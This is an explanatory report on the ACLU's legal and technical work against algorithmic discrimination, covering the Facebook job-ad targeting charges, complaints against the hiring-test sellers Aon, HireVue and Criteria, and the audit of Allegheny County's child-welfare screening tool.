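# The ACLU's work on algorithmic discrimination and federal AI civil-rights rules

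## The people, how the work began, and the law they use

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a non-profit organization that litigates, lobbies and campaigns over civil rights and constitutional freedoms in the United States. Since 2018 its national staff have worked on discrimination by automated decision systems. An automated decision system is software, with or without machine learning, that scores, ranks or sorts people or otherwise shapes a decision about them. Employers use these systems to assess job applicants, and landlords use them to assess prospective tenants. Lenders and public agencies use them too. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when such a system causes or worsens unequal treatment or results for a legally protected group. The ACLU has fought it by filing complaints against sellers of hiring tests, researching particular systems and proposing federal rules.

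### The staff

Olga Akselrod, senior counsel in the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, leads the legal work. She was previously a senior staff attorney in the program. The ACLU describes her field as algorithmic discrimination "in employment and other economic opportunities". She joined the ACLU in December 2019 after 13 years at the Innocence Project, which works to clear wrongly convicted people. Before that, she was assistant counsel at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which litigates civil-rights cases.

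Marissa Gerchick leads much of the technical work. The ACLU lists her as Data Science Manager and Algorithmic Justice Specialist on its Technology Team, and she was previously a data scientist on its Analytics Team. She has also worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee and at Stanford's Computational Policy Lab. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she is an affiliate, she worked at the AI company Hugging Face on user documentation about the purpose and performance of machine-learning models.

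ReNika Moore directs the Racial Justice Program and, according to the ACLU, oversees its litigation and advocacy. The ACLU (2026) named Akselrod and Brian Dimmick, a senior staff attorney in the Disability Rights Program, as its spokespeople on an October complaint about the test seller Criteria. In 2025 the ACLU listed Cody Venzke as senior policy counsel in its National Political Advocacy Department. By September 2026 the ACLU (2026) was quoting Jina John, also senior policy counsel in that department, on AI bills in Congress.

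Lawyers bringing a claim about software need someone who can work out what the software does. The lawyers take on the client, choose the statute and the agency or court, and argue the case. Gerchick does technical work for litigation, advocacy and public education, and publishes her own research, including work on a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Lawyers and data scientists sometimes write together. The ACLU lists a November 2023 essay under both Akselrod's and Gerchick's names. The essay is about algorithm audits, which are structured tests of how an automated system behaves, including whether its errors or results differ between groups.

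One client's case can also supply the facts for a wider complaint. The ACLU complained to the Federal Trade Commission about Aon, another seller of hiring tests. *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* explains that the ACLU concentrated on two products because it had already investigated them for a job applicant's case.

### Facebook's advertising menu

The work began with Facebook, more than a year before Akselrod arrived. On September 18, 2018, the ACLU, the employment law firm Outten & Golden and the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union representing over 700,000 workers, filed charges against Facebook and ten employers. The charges went to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. A charge is a formal discrimination complaint, and a worker normally has to file one before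 bringing a federal suit. The ACLU represented three women, the union and a proposed class of millions of women.

The dispute was over a Facebook menu that let employers choose whether to show a job ad to "All", "Men" or "Women". Galen Sherwin, a lawyer in the ACLU's Women's Rights Project, said in Good Morning America's *Do Facebook ads discriminate against women?* that "two out of three of those are illegal choices" for an employment ad. Ortutay (2018), in *ACLU: Facebook allows gender-biased job ads on its platform*, reproduced a job ad that the police department of Greensboro, North Carolina, had aimed at men aged 25 to 35 who lived, or had recently been, near Philadelphia. The other advertisers included a tire retailer, a roofing company and a moving company, and the ACLU alleged that most of the ads were for jobs in male-dominated fields.

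Facebook disclosed the ad's targeting only to people who received the ad and clicked "why am I seeing this." A woman whom the advertiser had excluded didn't see the ad and had no reason to suspect it existed.

Journalists found discriminatory ad targeting on Facebook before lawyers did. Starting in 2016, ProPublica reported that it had been able to buy housing ads that excluded African Americans and Jews, and it later found that companies such as Uber and Verizon Wireless had placed job ads that excluded users by age and gender. By the time the ACLU filed, other plaintiffs had already gone to court or to the EEOC over race, age and housing discrimination.

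Holding Facebook responsible was difficult because it was not the company doing the hiring, and federal law generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. The ACLU gave the EEOC three reasons to do so anyway. First, Facebook had built and ran the system that let employers choose their audience by sex and age, and it supplied the data for that choice. Second, it delivered the ads according to those choices. Third, it acted as a recruiter by connecting employers with possible employees. But Facebook already told advertisers that their ads must not discriminate, according to Biz New Orleans, so it could blame the advertisers who broke the rule.

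Facebook settled those charges on March 19, 2019, so neither the EEOC nor a court ruled on them. The agreement closed five actions, and the ACLU was counsel in one of them. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement with the company and the other plaintiffs, contains allegations and remedies but no finding that Facebook broke the law.

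The plaintiffs had challenged several of Facebook's ad-targeting tools. Advertisers could include or exclude users by sex or age, or by interests and behaviors that the plaintiffs said were stand-ins for race, national origin or family status. Advertisers could also target a very small area on the map. With "Lookalike Audience", an advertiser gave Facebook a list of its customers and Facebook found users who resembled them, so a firm whose customers were mostly young men could expect to reach more young men.

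Under the settlement, anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit had to use a separate portal. The portal did not allow targeting by age, gender, zip code or categories that appeared to relate to a protected trait. Advertisers could not target an area smaller than a 15-mile radius. Facebook kept its Lookalike Audience tool for these ads but agreed to stop using age, gender, religious views, zip codes and membership of Facebook groups in it. Facebook also agreed to let the plaintiffs test the platform and to meet them every six months for three years. The ACLU's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices* (2019) reports payments of nearly $3 million in three of the cases, for legal costs and for individual job seekers and consumers.

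The deal was a partial resolution, as Fortune (2019) called it. CWA and individual workers still had EEOC charges pending against more than 70 employers that had used the tools, along with a class action against large companies including T-Mobile and Amazon. In July 2019 the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that several of the advertisers had violated federal law, according to the ACLU's *Facebook EEOC Complaints*. Such a finding ends the agency's investigation in the worker's favor, but it is not a judgment, and an employer can still contest it in court.

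The settlement also dealt mainly with what advertisers could choose and what data went into Lookalike Audience. Facebook promised only to study bias arising inside its own models. Removing gender from a model's inputs does not guarantee balanced output, since other data can contain much of the same information.

The settlement also did little for outsiders who wanted to check for discrimination. The right to test that the ACLU had won covered only parties to the settlement, and only on Facebook. In *Facebook Settles Civil Rights Cases by Making Sweeping Changes to Its Online Ad Platform*, the ACLU pointed out that researchers and journalists who test websites for discrimination may face liability for breaking the sites' terms of service.

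The ACLU continued the argument about responsibility in friend-of-the-court briefs, with mixed results. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court let a woman pursue her claim that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex, and denied the company the usual platform immunity. A federal appeals court revived *Vargas v. Facebook*, a case about housing ads, the same year. But in *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company*, where an older woman challenged how property managers targeted their Facebook ads, another federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that she could not sue because she had not shown a personal injury, which is hard for people to prove when they never see the ad.

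### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Most of the ACLU's hiring cases rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A plaintiff can prove a violation in two ways.

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination because of a protected trait. An employer that picks "Men" from an ad-targeting menu has committed it, even if the employer has no hostility toward women and chose men only because most roofers are men. Disparate impact requires no intent and occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, in a segregated city, showing a job ad only to people within a mile of an office may exclude nearly all the Black users.

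The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company had required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. The requirements kept out Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that either had anything to do with performing the work. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991, in three steps:

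1. The worker identifies a particular employment practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it cannot, it loses.
3. If it can, the worker may still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less harm to the group, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

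Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, sums up the core of disparate impact doctrine as a question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows (2026) was defending the doctrine, in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, against a Trump administration that had turned against it. The doctrine matters a good deal for software because a vendor (the company that builds or sells the tool) seldom programs the tool to reject women or Black applicants on purpose.

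The first step is usually to compare selection rates, and the best-known test is the four-fifths rule, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible disparate impact. Suppose 200 white and 100 Black applicants take an online test, and 100 of the white applicants and 30 of the Black applicants pass. The pass rates are 50% and 30%, so the ratio is 60%, which is below the 80% threshold. If 40 Black applicants passed, the ratio would be exactly 80% and the rule would not flag the test.

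The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. If five of ten applicants in one group pass and three of ten in another, the ratio of the pass rates is 60%, which the rule flags. One more pass in the second group would remove the flag, so the result may well be luck. With 10,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 90%, which the rule does not flag, although chance could hardly explain a gap of 500 people. Courts therefore look at statistical significance as well. A vendor's assurance that its test satisfies the rule does not settle whether the test is lawful.

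### Disability

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) adds restrictions that Title VII does not have. Before making a conditional job offer, an employer may not require a medical examination or ask questions that are likely to reveal a disability. It may ask whether the applicant can do the tasks of the job. After the offer, it may require an examination if it requires one of everyone entering that kind of job. The argument over a computerized test is whether it counts as a medical examination or a disability-related question, which would bar its use before the offer. For example, a personality questionnaire that seems like small talk to most applicants may look like a clinical screening to a psychologist.

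The ADA also restricts tests that screen out, or tend to screen out, a person with a disability, unless the employer can show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Screening out one person is enough for the restriction to apply, so the four-fifths rule matters less here. That rule would also be hard to apply because disabilities differ widely, and an employer that may not ask about them before an offer often lacks the counts needed to compare selection rates.

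Applicants are also entitled to reasonable accommodation, such as a different format or another way of showing the same skill. The ACLU explains in *Know Your Digital Rights* that this covers online assessments, games and recorded video interviews. But applicants need to know what a test measures to recognize that an accommodation might help, and the ACLU notes that people often do not know an automated tool is evaluating them.

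### Housing, credit and the Federal Trade Commission

The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing sales, rentals, mortgages and advertising because of race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability or the presence of children. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in every part of a credit transaction, and the traits it protects include age, marital status and income from public assistance.

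Title VII applies to employers, unions and employment agencies, and a company that only sells a test does not clearly belong to any of those groups. The ACLU's claim that Facebook acted as a recruiter was one way around this problem. Another is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can stop "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by businesses generally under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act.

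A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. A vendor that advertises a test as free of bias without good grounds may be deceiving the employers who buy it, and the FTC can act without first finding an applicant who was rejected because of the test. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The ACLU used both theories against Aon. Deception is the safer theory because FTC commissioners have disagreed over whether unfairness covers discrimination.

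Anyone can file a complaint with the FTC, but the agency has no duty to investigate. If the agency does nothing, neither the ACLU nor a rejected applicant can sue under section 5.

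## Three complaints about hiring tests: Aon, HireVue and Criteria

### Aon

Aon Consulting sells online tests that employers use in hiring and promotion. The company says it gives more than 30 million assessments a year in 90 countries, and its marketing cites a customer that used one to screen out 62% of applicants. In late 2023, the ACLU and its co-counsel, the law firm Winston Cooks, filed class-wide EEOC charges against Aon and an employer that used its tests, on behalf of a biracial autistic job applicant (ACLU, 2024). The ACLU also filed a complaint against Aon with the FTC on May 30, 2024 (ACLU, 2024).

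The FTC complaint focuses on three products. ADEPT-15 is a personality test that scores people on 15 traits, including "Liveliness", "Awareness" and "Positivity". It shows two statements at a time. The test-taker picks the one they agree with more and marks how strongly they agree, and cannot skip a pair or reject both. Aon generally pairs statements that sound equally flattering, so that applicants can't simply choose the more flattering one. As the test goes on, an algorithm estimates the person's traits and picks the next pair from a pool of more than 1,000 statements. Someone who seems to score low on a trait gets more statements aimed at low scorers.

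The ACLU set some of these statements beside two questionnaires that clinicians use when assessing people for autism, the Autism Spectrum Quotient (AQ) and the Ritvo scale (RAADS-R):

| ADEPT-15 | Clinical questionnaire |
|---|---|
| "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." | "It is very difficult for me to understand when someone is embarrassed or jealous." (RAADS-R) |
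| "I do better when things are consistent and predictable." | "New situations make me anxious." (AQ) |
| "I have been told on occasion that I offended someone without even realizing it." | "I am often surprised when others tell me I have been rude." (RAADS-R) |

The ACLU had only a few of Aon's statements to compare, and some came from its client's memory, so their wording may not be exact.

The resemblance does not show how autistic people score on ADEPT-15, so the ACLU relied on research into the Five Factor Model, a standard account of personality on which Aon based ten of the test's 15 traits. In a meta-analysis the ACLU cites, Lodi-Smith and colleagues (2019) found that autism was associated with higher neuroticism and lower extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. The ACLU infers that autistic applicants will tend to score at the extremes of Aon's scales, where Aon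 tells employers in its guide to consider scores carefully. This is plausible, but the complaint contains no ADEPT-15 results from autistic people. Aon has advertised a case study in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who did not. That comparison doesn't separate autism from other disabilities, and it misses anyone who didn't report a disability they had.

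Aon also claimed to have designed ADEPT-15 "from the ground up" to show minimal differences by disability. The ACLU found only one step toward that goal in 166 pages of technical documentation. Aon had sent the statements to outside lawyers, who flagged words such as "seeing" and "hearing". The ACLU found no sign that Aon had consulted autistic people or psychologists who understood autism.

The same documentation raises doubts about the test's consistency. When people took ADEPT-15 twice, two weeks apart, ten of the 15 traits had a reliability below 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect. "Awareness", the trait closest to the autism questionnaires, had the lowest, at 0.44. Aon's own blog had advised employers not to buy tests with a reliability below 0.7.

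vidAssess-AI applies the same personality model to recorded interviews. Software turns the applicant's speech into text, and a language model then tags words and phrases as positive or negative signs of particular ADEPT-15 traits. Aon does not score facial expressions or other visual cues, because it considers that technology too immature and likely to introduce bias.

Most of the evidence against vidAssess-AI comes from tests of similar technology. According to research by one of its developers, it used IBM's speech-to-text service. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found that an IBM system made about twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, though the ACLU acknowledges that Aon may use a different version. The ACLU also cites studies that found racial and disability bias in versions of BERT, the language model that Aon adapted. None of this research measured vidAssess-AI's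 scores, and Aon has not published technical documentation that would let outsiders check them.

The ACLU has data on gridChallenge itself, a working-memory test presented as a game. The applicant memorizes the position and order of highlighted shapes, does a distracting task such as judging whether a pattern is symmetrical, and then recalls the shapes. In Aon's own study, Black test-takers scored on average 0.48 standard deviations below white test-takers. (Standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The gap was 0.38 for people of two or more ethnicities, 0.37 for Hispanic or Latino test-takers and 0.35 for Asian test-takers. Two of Aon's other reasoning and information-processing tests had larger gaps between Black and white test-takers, of 0.86 and 1.21.

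A gap in average scores is not yet a gap in hiring, because the effect depends on where the employer sets the pass mark. As an illustration, assume that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the Black average is 0.48 standard deviations lower:

| White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.63 |
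| 10% | 4% | 0.39 |

The four-fifths rule flags ratios below 0.80, so it flags the last two pass marks but not the first. On these assumptions, the ratio drops below 0.80 once the test fails more than about a fifth of white applicants. Real results would also depend on who applies and on how the employer combines the score with interviews and other information. The complaint has no figures on whom employers hired.

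A test with such a gap can still be lawful if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The usual evidence is a study of whether people who score higher also do the job better. Aon's documentation describes such a study for GAME, gridChallenge's predecessor, but not for gridChallenge. The ACLU argues that the two tests differ too much for one study to cover both.

The ACLU argues to the FTC that Aon's advertising was deceptive because Aon's own documents contradicted its claims that the tests were "bias-free" and had "no adverse impact". The argument is strongest for gridChallenge, because Aon had measured the racial gaps itself. Aon could reply that "adverse impact" refers to selection results, which depend on the employer's pass mark, but its advertising didn't include that qualification. The ACLU also argues that Aon misled applicants by telling them in a guide for test-takers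 that "there is no possibility of bias", which could discourage an autistic applicant from asking for an accommodation. The ACLU asked the FTC to stop these claims and make Aon pause sales until it had eliminated the discrimination.

Aon told the trade publication Legal Dive that its tests follow industry best practices and EEOC guidelines, and that clients use them "in addition to other screenings and reviews". The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so until the agency acts, outsiders cannot tell whether a complaint like this one has led to an investigation.

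The dispute before the EEOC appears to have moved to court. In December 2025 Winston Cooks filed a proposed class action in Illinois against Aon and MarketStar, which runs sales teams for other companies. The ACLU is not counsel in the suit, but Cooks, like the client it has described, is biracial and autistic, took ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge, and filed an EEOC charge in November 2023. According to *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025), by the lawyers Winston, Cooks and Logan, the EEOC dismissed that charge and notified him of his right to sue. He had 90 days to sue after receiving the notice, so it probably reached him in September 2025 or later. That September the EEOC told its offices to close disparate-impact charges, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), but *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* does not link the dismissal to that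 order.

The suit has some weak points. The lawyers allege that MarketStar automatically rejects or downgrades low scorers, often before a person has read their résumés. But their client interviewed with a recruiter and with sales staff, and thought the interviews went well, so software alone did not reject him. The lawyers also allege that Black test-takers' average score was below four-fifths of the top group's average. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so a ratio of average scores does not show that an employer failed it. They say Aon's gridChallenge study covered only 350 people. Chance could therefore affect its results more than those for GAME, which roughly 8,000 people took, though the gap between Black and white test-takers was about the same on both tests.

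### HireVue and Intuit

The complaint of March 19, 2025 concerns D.K.'s application for a promotion at Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax and where she had worked seasonally since 2019. D.K. is Pawnee and Deaf, speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. The ACLU, its Colorado affiliate, the non-profit law firm Public Justice and the law firm Eisenberg & Baum filed her complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. It names Intuit and HireVue, which supplied the video interview she took.

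D.K. had already had trouble with speech recognition at Intuit, according to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*. In her first job there, she answered customers' calls, and Intuit's software measured how closely she followed her script. It misheard her and wrongly reported that she was departing from the script. Her supervisors told her they could do nothing about the measure, and Intuit moved her from calls to text chat. She earned a bonus every year and in 2021 was promoted to a position supporting about 400 tax associates.

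After the 2023 tax season, D.K. warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. Her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion to seasonal manager, and in June 2024 Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview, in which a recorded speaker asks questions and the applicant records answers within a time limit. D.K. asked for a human captioner. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but she found no such option when she began the interview. She relied on her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words.

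Intuit rejected D.K. in August. In September she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers" and to "practice active listening". She called the listening advice "not only ignorant" but "deeply offensive" in a piece for the ACLU of Oklahoma.

The ACLU alleges that HireVue's software may also have misjudged her answers. HireVue's AI can process an interview in three stages. Speech recognition transcribes the recording, a language model interprets the transcript, and another model scores the answer against the skills the employer wants. An early mistake can therefore affect the score. For example, if an applicant says "I would hear both sides" but the transcript reads "I would hire both sides", the later models would assess the wrong sentence because they work from the transcript.

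Such mistakes are common with deaf speakers. Zhao and colleagues (2024), whom the ACLU cites, found that several speech-recognition systems performed about ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, getting about half their words wrong on average. Other research the ACLU cites found higher error rates for Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers of English. These studies tested widely available systems, not HireVue's product. The script-checking software is more relevant to D.K.'s case because it misheard her, but it was not the system Intuit used.

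HireVue denies that its AI scored her. Chief executive Jeremy Friedman told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit also called the allegations meritless and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

The ACLU offers little evidence that AI evaluated D.K.'s interview. The ACLU alleges that AI "can be used" to transcribe and interpret answers, and that D.K. believed the feedback came from HireVue's automated analysis because of the return address and the generic wording. Intuit's records of the interview should show who or what evaluated her, but the ACLU said in its complaint that Intuit had handed over few documents from her personnel file.

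If Friedman is right, the argument about transcription errors fails. The accommodation claim would still stand, because it concerns whether D.K. could follow the questions. An applicant who misses part of a question may give a less direct answer, even if a person grades it. Intuit could still argue that the browser's captions were good enough, or that other candidates were stronger.

The complaint alleges violations of the ADA, Title VII and Colorado's anti-discrimination law. The ACLU argues that HireVue is liable along with Intuit because it acted as an employment agency, as Intuit's agent, or as an indirect employer by controlling access to the job. It also argues that HireVue violated Colorado law by aiding and abetting Intuit. No outcome from either agency appears to be public.

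The leading court case on vendor liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a rejected job applicant is suing a seller of hiring software. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), a federal judge in California let the case proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that in June 2026 claims under California law also survived, because Workday has its headquarters in the state. None of these rulings found that Workday's tools discriminated.

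### Criteria

The ACLU and its Northern California affiliate filed their complaint against Criteria Corporation on October 6, 2026. It focuses on Emotify, which Criteria sells as a measure of emotional intelligence. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions.

Emotify has people identify emotions in faces, whereas Aon's test asks whether they find faces hard to read. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a similar clinical exercise, has people judge emotions from photographs of the area around the eyes. The ACLU argues that Emotify is so close to clinical tests for autism that it is probably a medical or psychological examination, or at least a disability-related inquiry. The ADA and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act both forbid employers to use either before a conditional job offer.

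This theory requires less evidence than the others. To show that a test screens out autistic people, a lawyer needs evidence of its effect on them. A medical examination before a job offer is unlawful even if the applicant passes it, so the dispute is about whether Emotify is a medical examination. That helps the ACLU, whose announcement gives no figures on how autistic applicants score on Emotify or how often employers reject them.

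Courts have applied the rule to personality tests. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a company required employees seeking promotion to answer questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a test that psychologists use to diagnose mental illness. The company argued that it was only measuring traits relevant to work. A federal appeals court held that the test was a medical examination because it was designed at least in part to reveal mental illness. Emotify is a harder case because Criteria sells it for hiring and the ACLU's argument is that it resembles a clinical test. Criteria could also argue that some jobs require skill at reading emotions, and that an employer may ask about that skill before making an offer. That defense would be more convincing for a counseling job than for a warehouse job.

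The complaint went to the California Civil Rights Department, which enforces the state's employment discrimination law. Grayce Zelphin of the ACLU of Northern California called the state a leader in protecting people from discriminatory automated systems. Under state regulations that took effect in October 2025, an automated test or game may be an unlawful medical inquiry if it elicits information about a disability. The ACLU's theory about Emotify is close to this. A state agency can also still pursue disparate impact claims under state law, even though the EEOC has retreated from them. That probably matters for the rest of the complaint, which raises concerns about race and sex as well as disability.

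Those concerns involve Criteria's cognitive and personality tests and its AI tools for video interviews and for supervising online exams. The ACLU argues that the AI tools can perform worse for disabled applicants, people with accents, and Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers. Criteria does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly, and the department has not announced a finding.

### The case for testing

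Vendors argue that employers who stop using tests will fall back on something worse. Aon says in its marketing that interviewers bring their own biases and are swayed by first impressions, whereas a test puts every candidate through the same process. An employer can also check a test's results by group, which is much harder to do with a manager's hunches.

Research gives this argument some support. Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of studies on how well hiring methods predict job performance. They concluded that earlier researchers had substantially overestimated how well cognitive tests do this, a finding the ACLU cites against Aon. But on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), their revised estimate for cognitive tests was 0.31, still higher than the 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions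 and is graded by the same standard, did best at 0.42. In HireVue's recorded interviews, every candidate also gets the same questions, so the format has some merit, provided that applicants can understand the questions and the grading is accurate.

These averages cover whole categories of test, but an employer has to defend a particular test for a particular job. Aon markets ADEPT-15 for "all functions and roles" and includes it in a package for hiring commercial drivers and machine operators. The ACLU doubts that any combination of the test's 15 traits relates closely enough to driving a truck or running a machine to justify turning away an autistic applicant.

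## Auditing algorithms: child welfare in Allegheny County and hiring tools in New York

The ACLU's complaints about hiring tests rely on research into similar products, because its staff could not test the products themselves. But Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gave them records and model weights for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child neglect to help county staff decide which families to investigate.

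### How the tool scores a family

The county introduced the tool in August 2016. State law requires it to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect, so the score matters only for other reports, such as those about truancy or a parent's drug use. For each child in the household, the tool estimates the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each piece of information a weight. The developers chose from about 800 variables in the county's records on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, public benefits, births, and mental health and addiction services.

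*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by Gerchick and colleagues at the ACLU and the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes how those probabilities become scores. The developers ranked the probabilities for a set of referrals from 2010 to 2014 and divided the ranking into 20 equal bands. A child in the top band scores 20. The score is therefore a rank rather than a probability, and the authorities remove fewer than half of the children who score 20.

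Call screeners see one result for the whole household. If any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the report gets a "high-risk" label and the default is to investigate. If every child scores 12 or less and is at least seven years old, the label is "low-risk" and the default is to dismiss the report. A supervisor can override either default. In all other cases, the screener sees the highest score in the household and decides whether to investigate.

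The audit gives the example of a report about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has two siblings, a 10-year-old who scores 10 and a 15-year-old who scores 18. The county would label the family high-risk because of the 15-year-old's score, although the report was about the youngest child.

### What the auditors found

The auditors had the weights for several versions of the tool, three months of live data from early 2021, and records very similar to those used to develop version 2. They did not have the data used to develop version 3, which the county was using by the time they published. Most of their results therefore describe an updated version 2, applied to referrals from 2010 to 2014.

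The auditors first recalculated the scores under different rules for combining children. By design, about 15% of individual records score 18 or more. A household with several children has several chances to reach 18. If three children each had an independent 15% chance, the household's chance would be 39%. Siblings' scores are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Under the county's rules, 33% of Black households would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20% of other households. The auditors counted a household as Black if records listed anyone on the report as Black. Household size did not explain the gap, since Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size. When the auditors scored children individually, Black and non-Black families had similar shares in every score band except the lowest and the highest.

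This is the ACLU's best example for its central argument, that technical choices in such a tool are policy decisions. The county could have shown screeners a separate score for each child, or only the score of the child the report was about, and each choice would flag different families. The ACLU objects that the county and its developers made such choices without meaningful democratic oversight, although the county says it consulted the community before launching the tool. The county had reason to consider siblings, because its staff already had to assess every child on a report before the tool existed, and an older child may be in danger. These are good reasons to show screeners all the scores, but weaker reasons to merge them.

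The auditors also rebuilt the model without some of the records and measured its performance with the developers' own metric, the "area under the curve". This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.739, and the version without juvenile-probation records scored 0.737. Leaving out behavioral-health records also made very little difference.

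The auditors found people in the data who matched on every variable in the model except whether the alleged perpetrator had any behavioral-health history. Having a history added between zero and three points to the score. Three points can raise a child's score from 15 to 18, which changes the default from the screener's choice to an investigation. The behavioral-health records come from public agencies, so a parent who sees a private therapist probably does not appear in them.

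Some variables create a similar problem by recording whether a person has ever been eligible for a public benefit such as Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes, or has ever been in the county jail. A family cannot change these facts later. At least one of the public-benefits variables applied to 97% of Black households and 80% of others. The jail variable applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others. Such variables make past poverty count against a parent. The ACLU also points out that benefits databases can contain serious errors. The county told the Associated Press that it had since removed some variables, including those on welfare benefits.

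Dropping all the "ever" variables again reduced the model's performance only slightly, to 0.737. It also did little to reduce racial disparity. In referrals with five or more people, the gap between Black and other households in the rate of recommended investigations fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The result supports the ACLU's claim that the county could do without these records, but suggests that most of the disparity has other sources.

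### The replies, and what staff do with the scores

The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published. When Ho and Burke of the Associated Press asked about the ACLU's criticisms for *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* (2023), the county also declined to answer, but it told them that data related to disability can be "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need more support. The tool's lead developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, said they publish the variables and methods for each model. They had called one of their statistical cutoffs "rather arbitrary" in 2017, but said the remark concerned their exploration of more than 800 variables more than five years earlier.

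In April 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defended the tool at greater length in a review of the research. According to the review, before the county used the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The county probably measured risk with the tool's own scores, which would make these figures weaker evidence in the tool's favor.

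The review also credits the tool with narrowing racial gaps. Much of the evidence comes from *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, a 2023 paper by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan. They compared Black and white children before and after the tool's introduction, and used reports the tool could not affect to account for other changes over time. Among the highest-risk reports, they estimated that the gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of the three researchers built the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues published a journal version in July 2026.

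Stanford researchers commissioned by the county also found smaller gaps. According to the county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the gap in investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared. But the county marks neither change as statistically significant, and it changed other policies over the same period. A randomized trial of a similar tool in Colorado avoids the problem of other policy changes. Its report, *Better Together?* (2025), estimates that the tool cut investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise.

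These findings can be true alongside the ACLU's. The ACLU examined the scores, while the other researchers examined what staff decided after seeing them. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared the two for the tool's first version:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
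|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Scores alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The last row assumes an investigation for every child whose score the researchers classed as high, which the county has never required. Staff decisions made with the tool were much less unequal than the scores, but barely less unequal than they had been without it. Stapleton and colleagues first found the scores more accurate than the staff. After the county sent corrected data, the result reversed, and they concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

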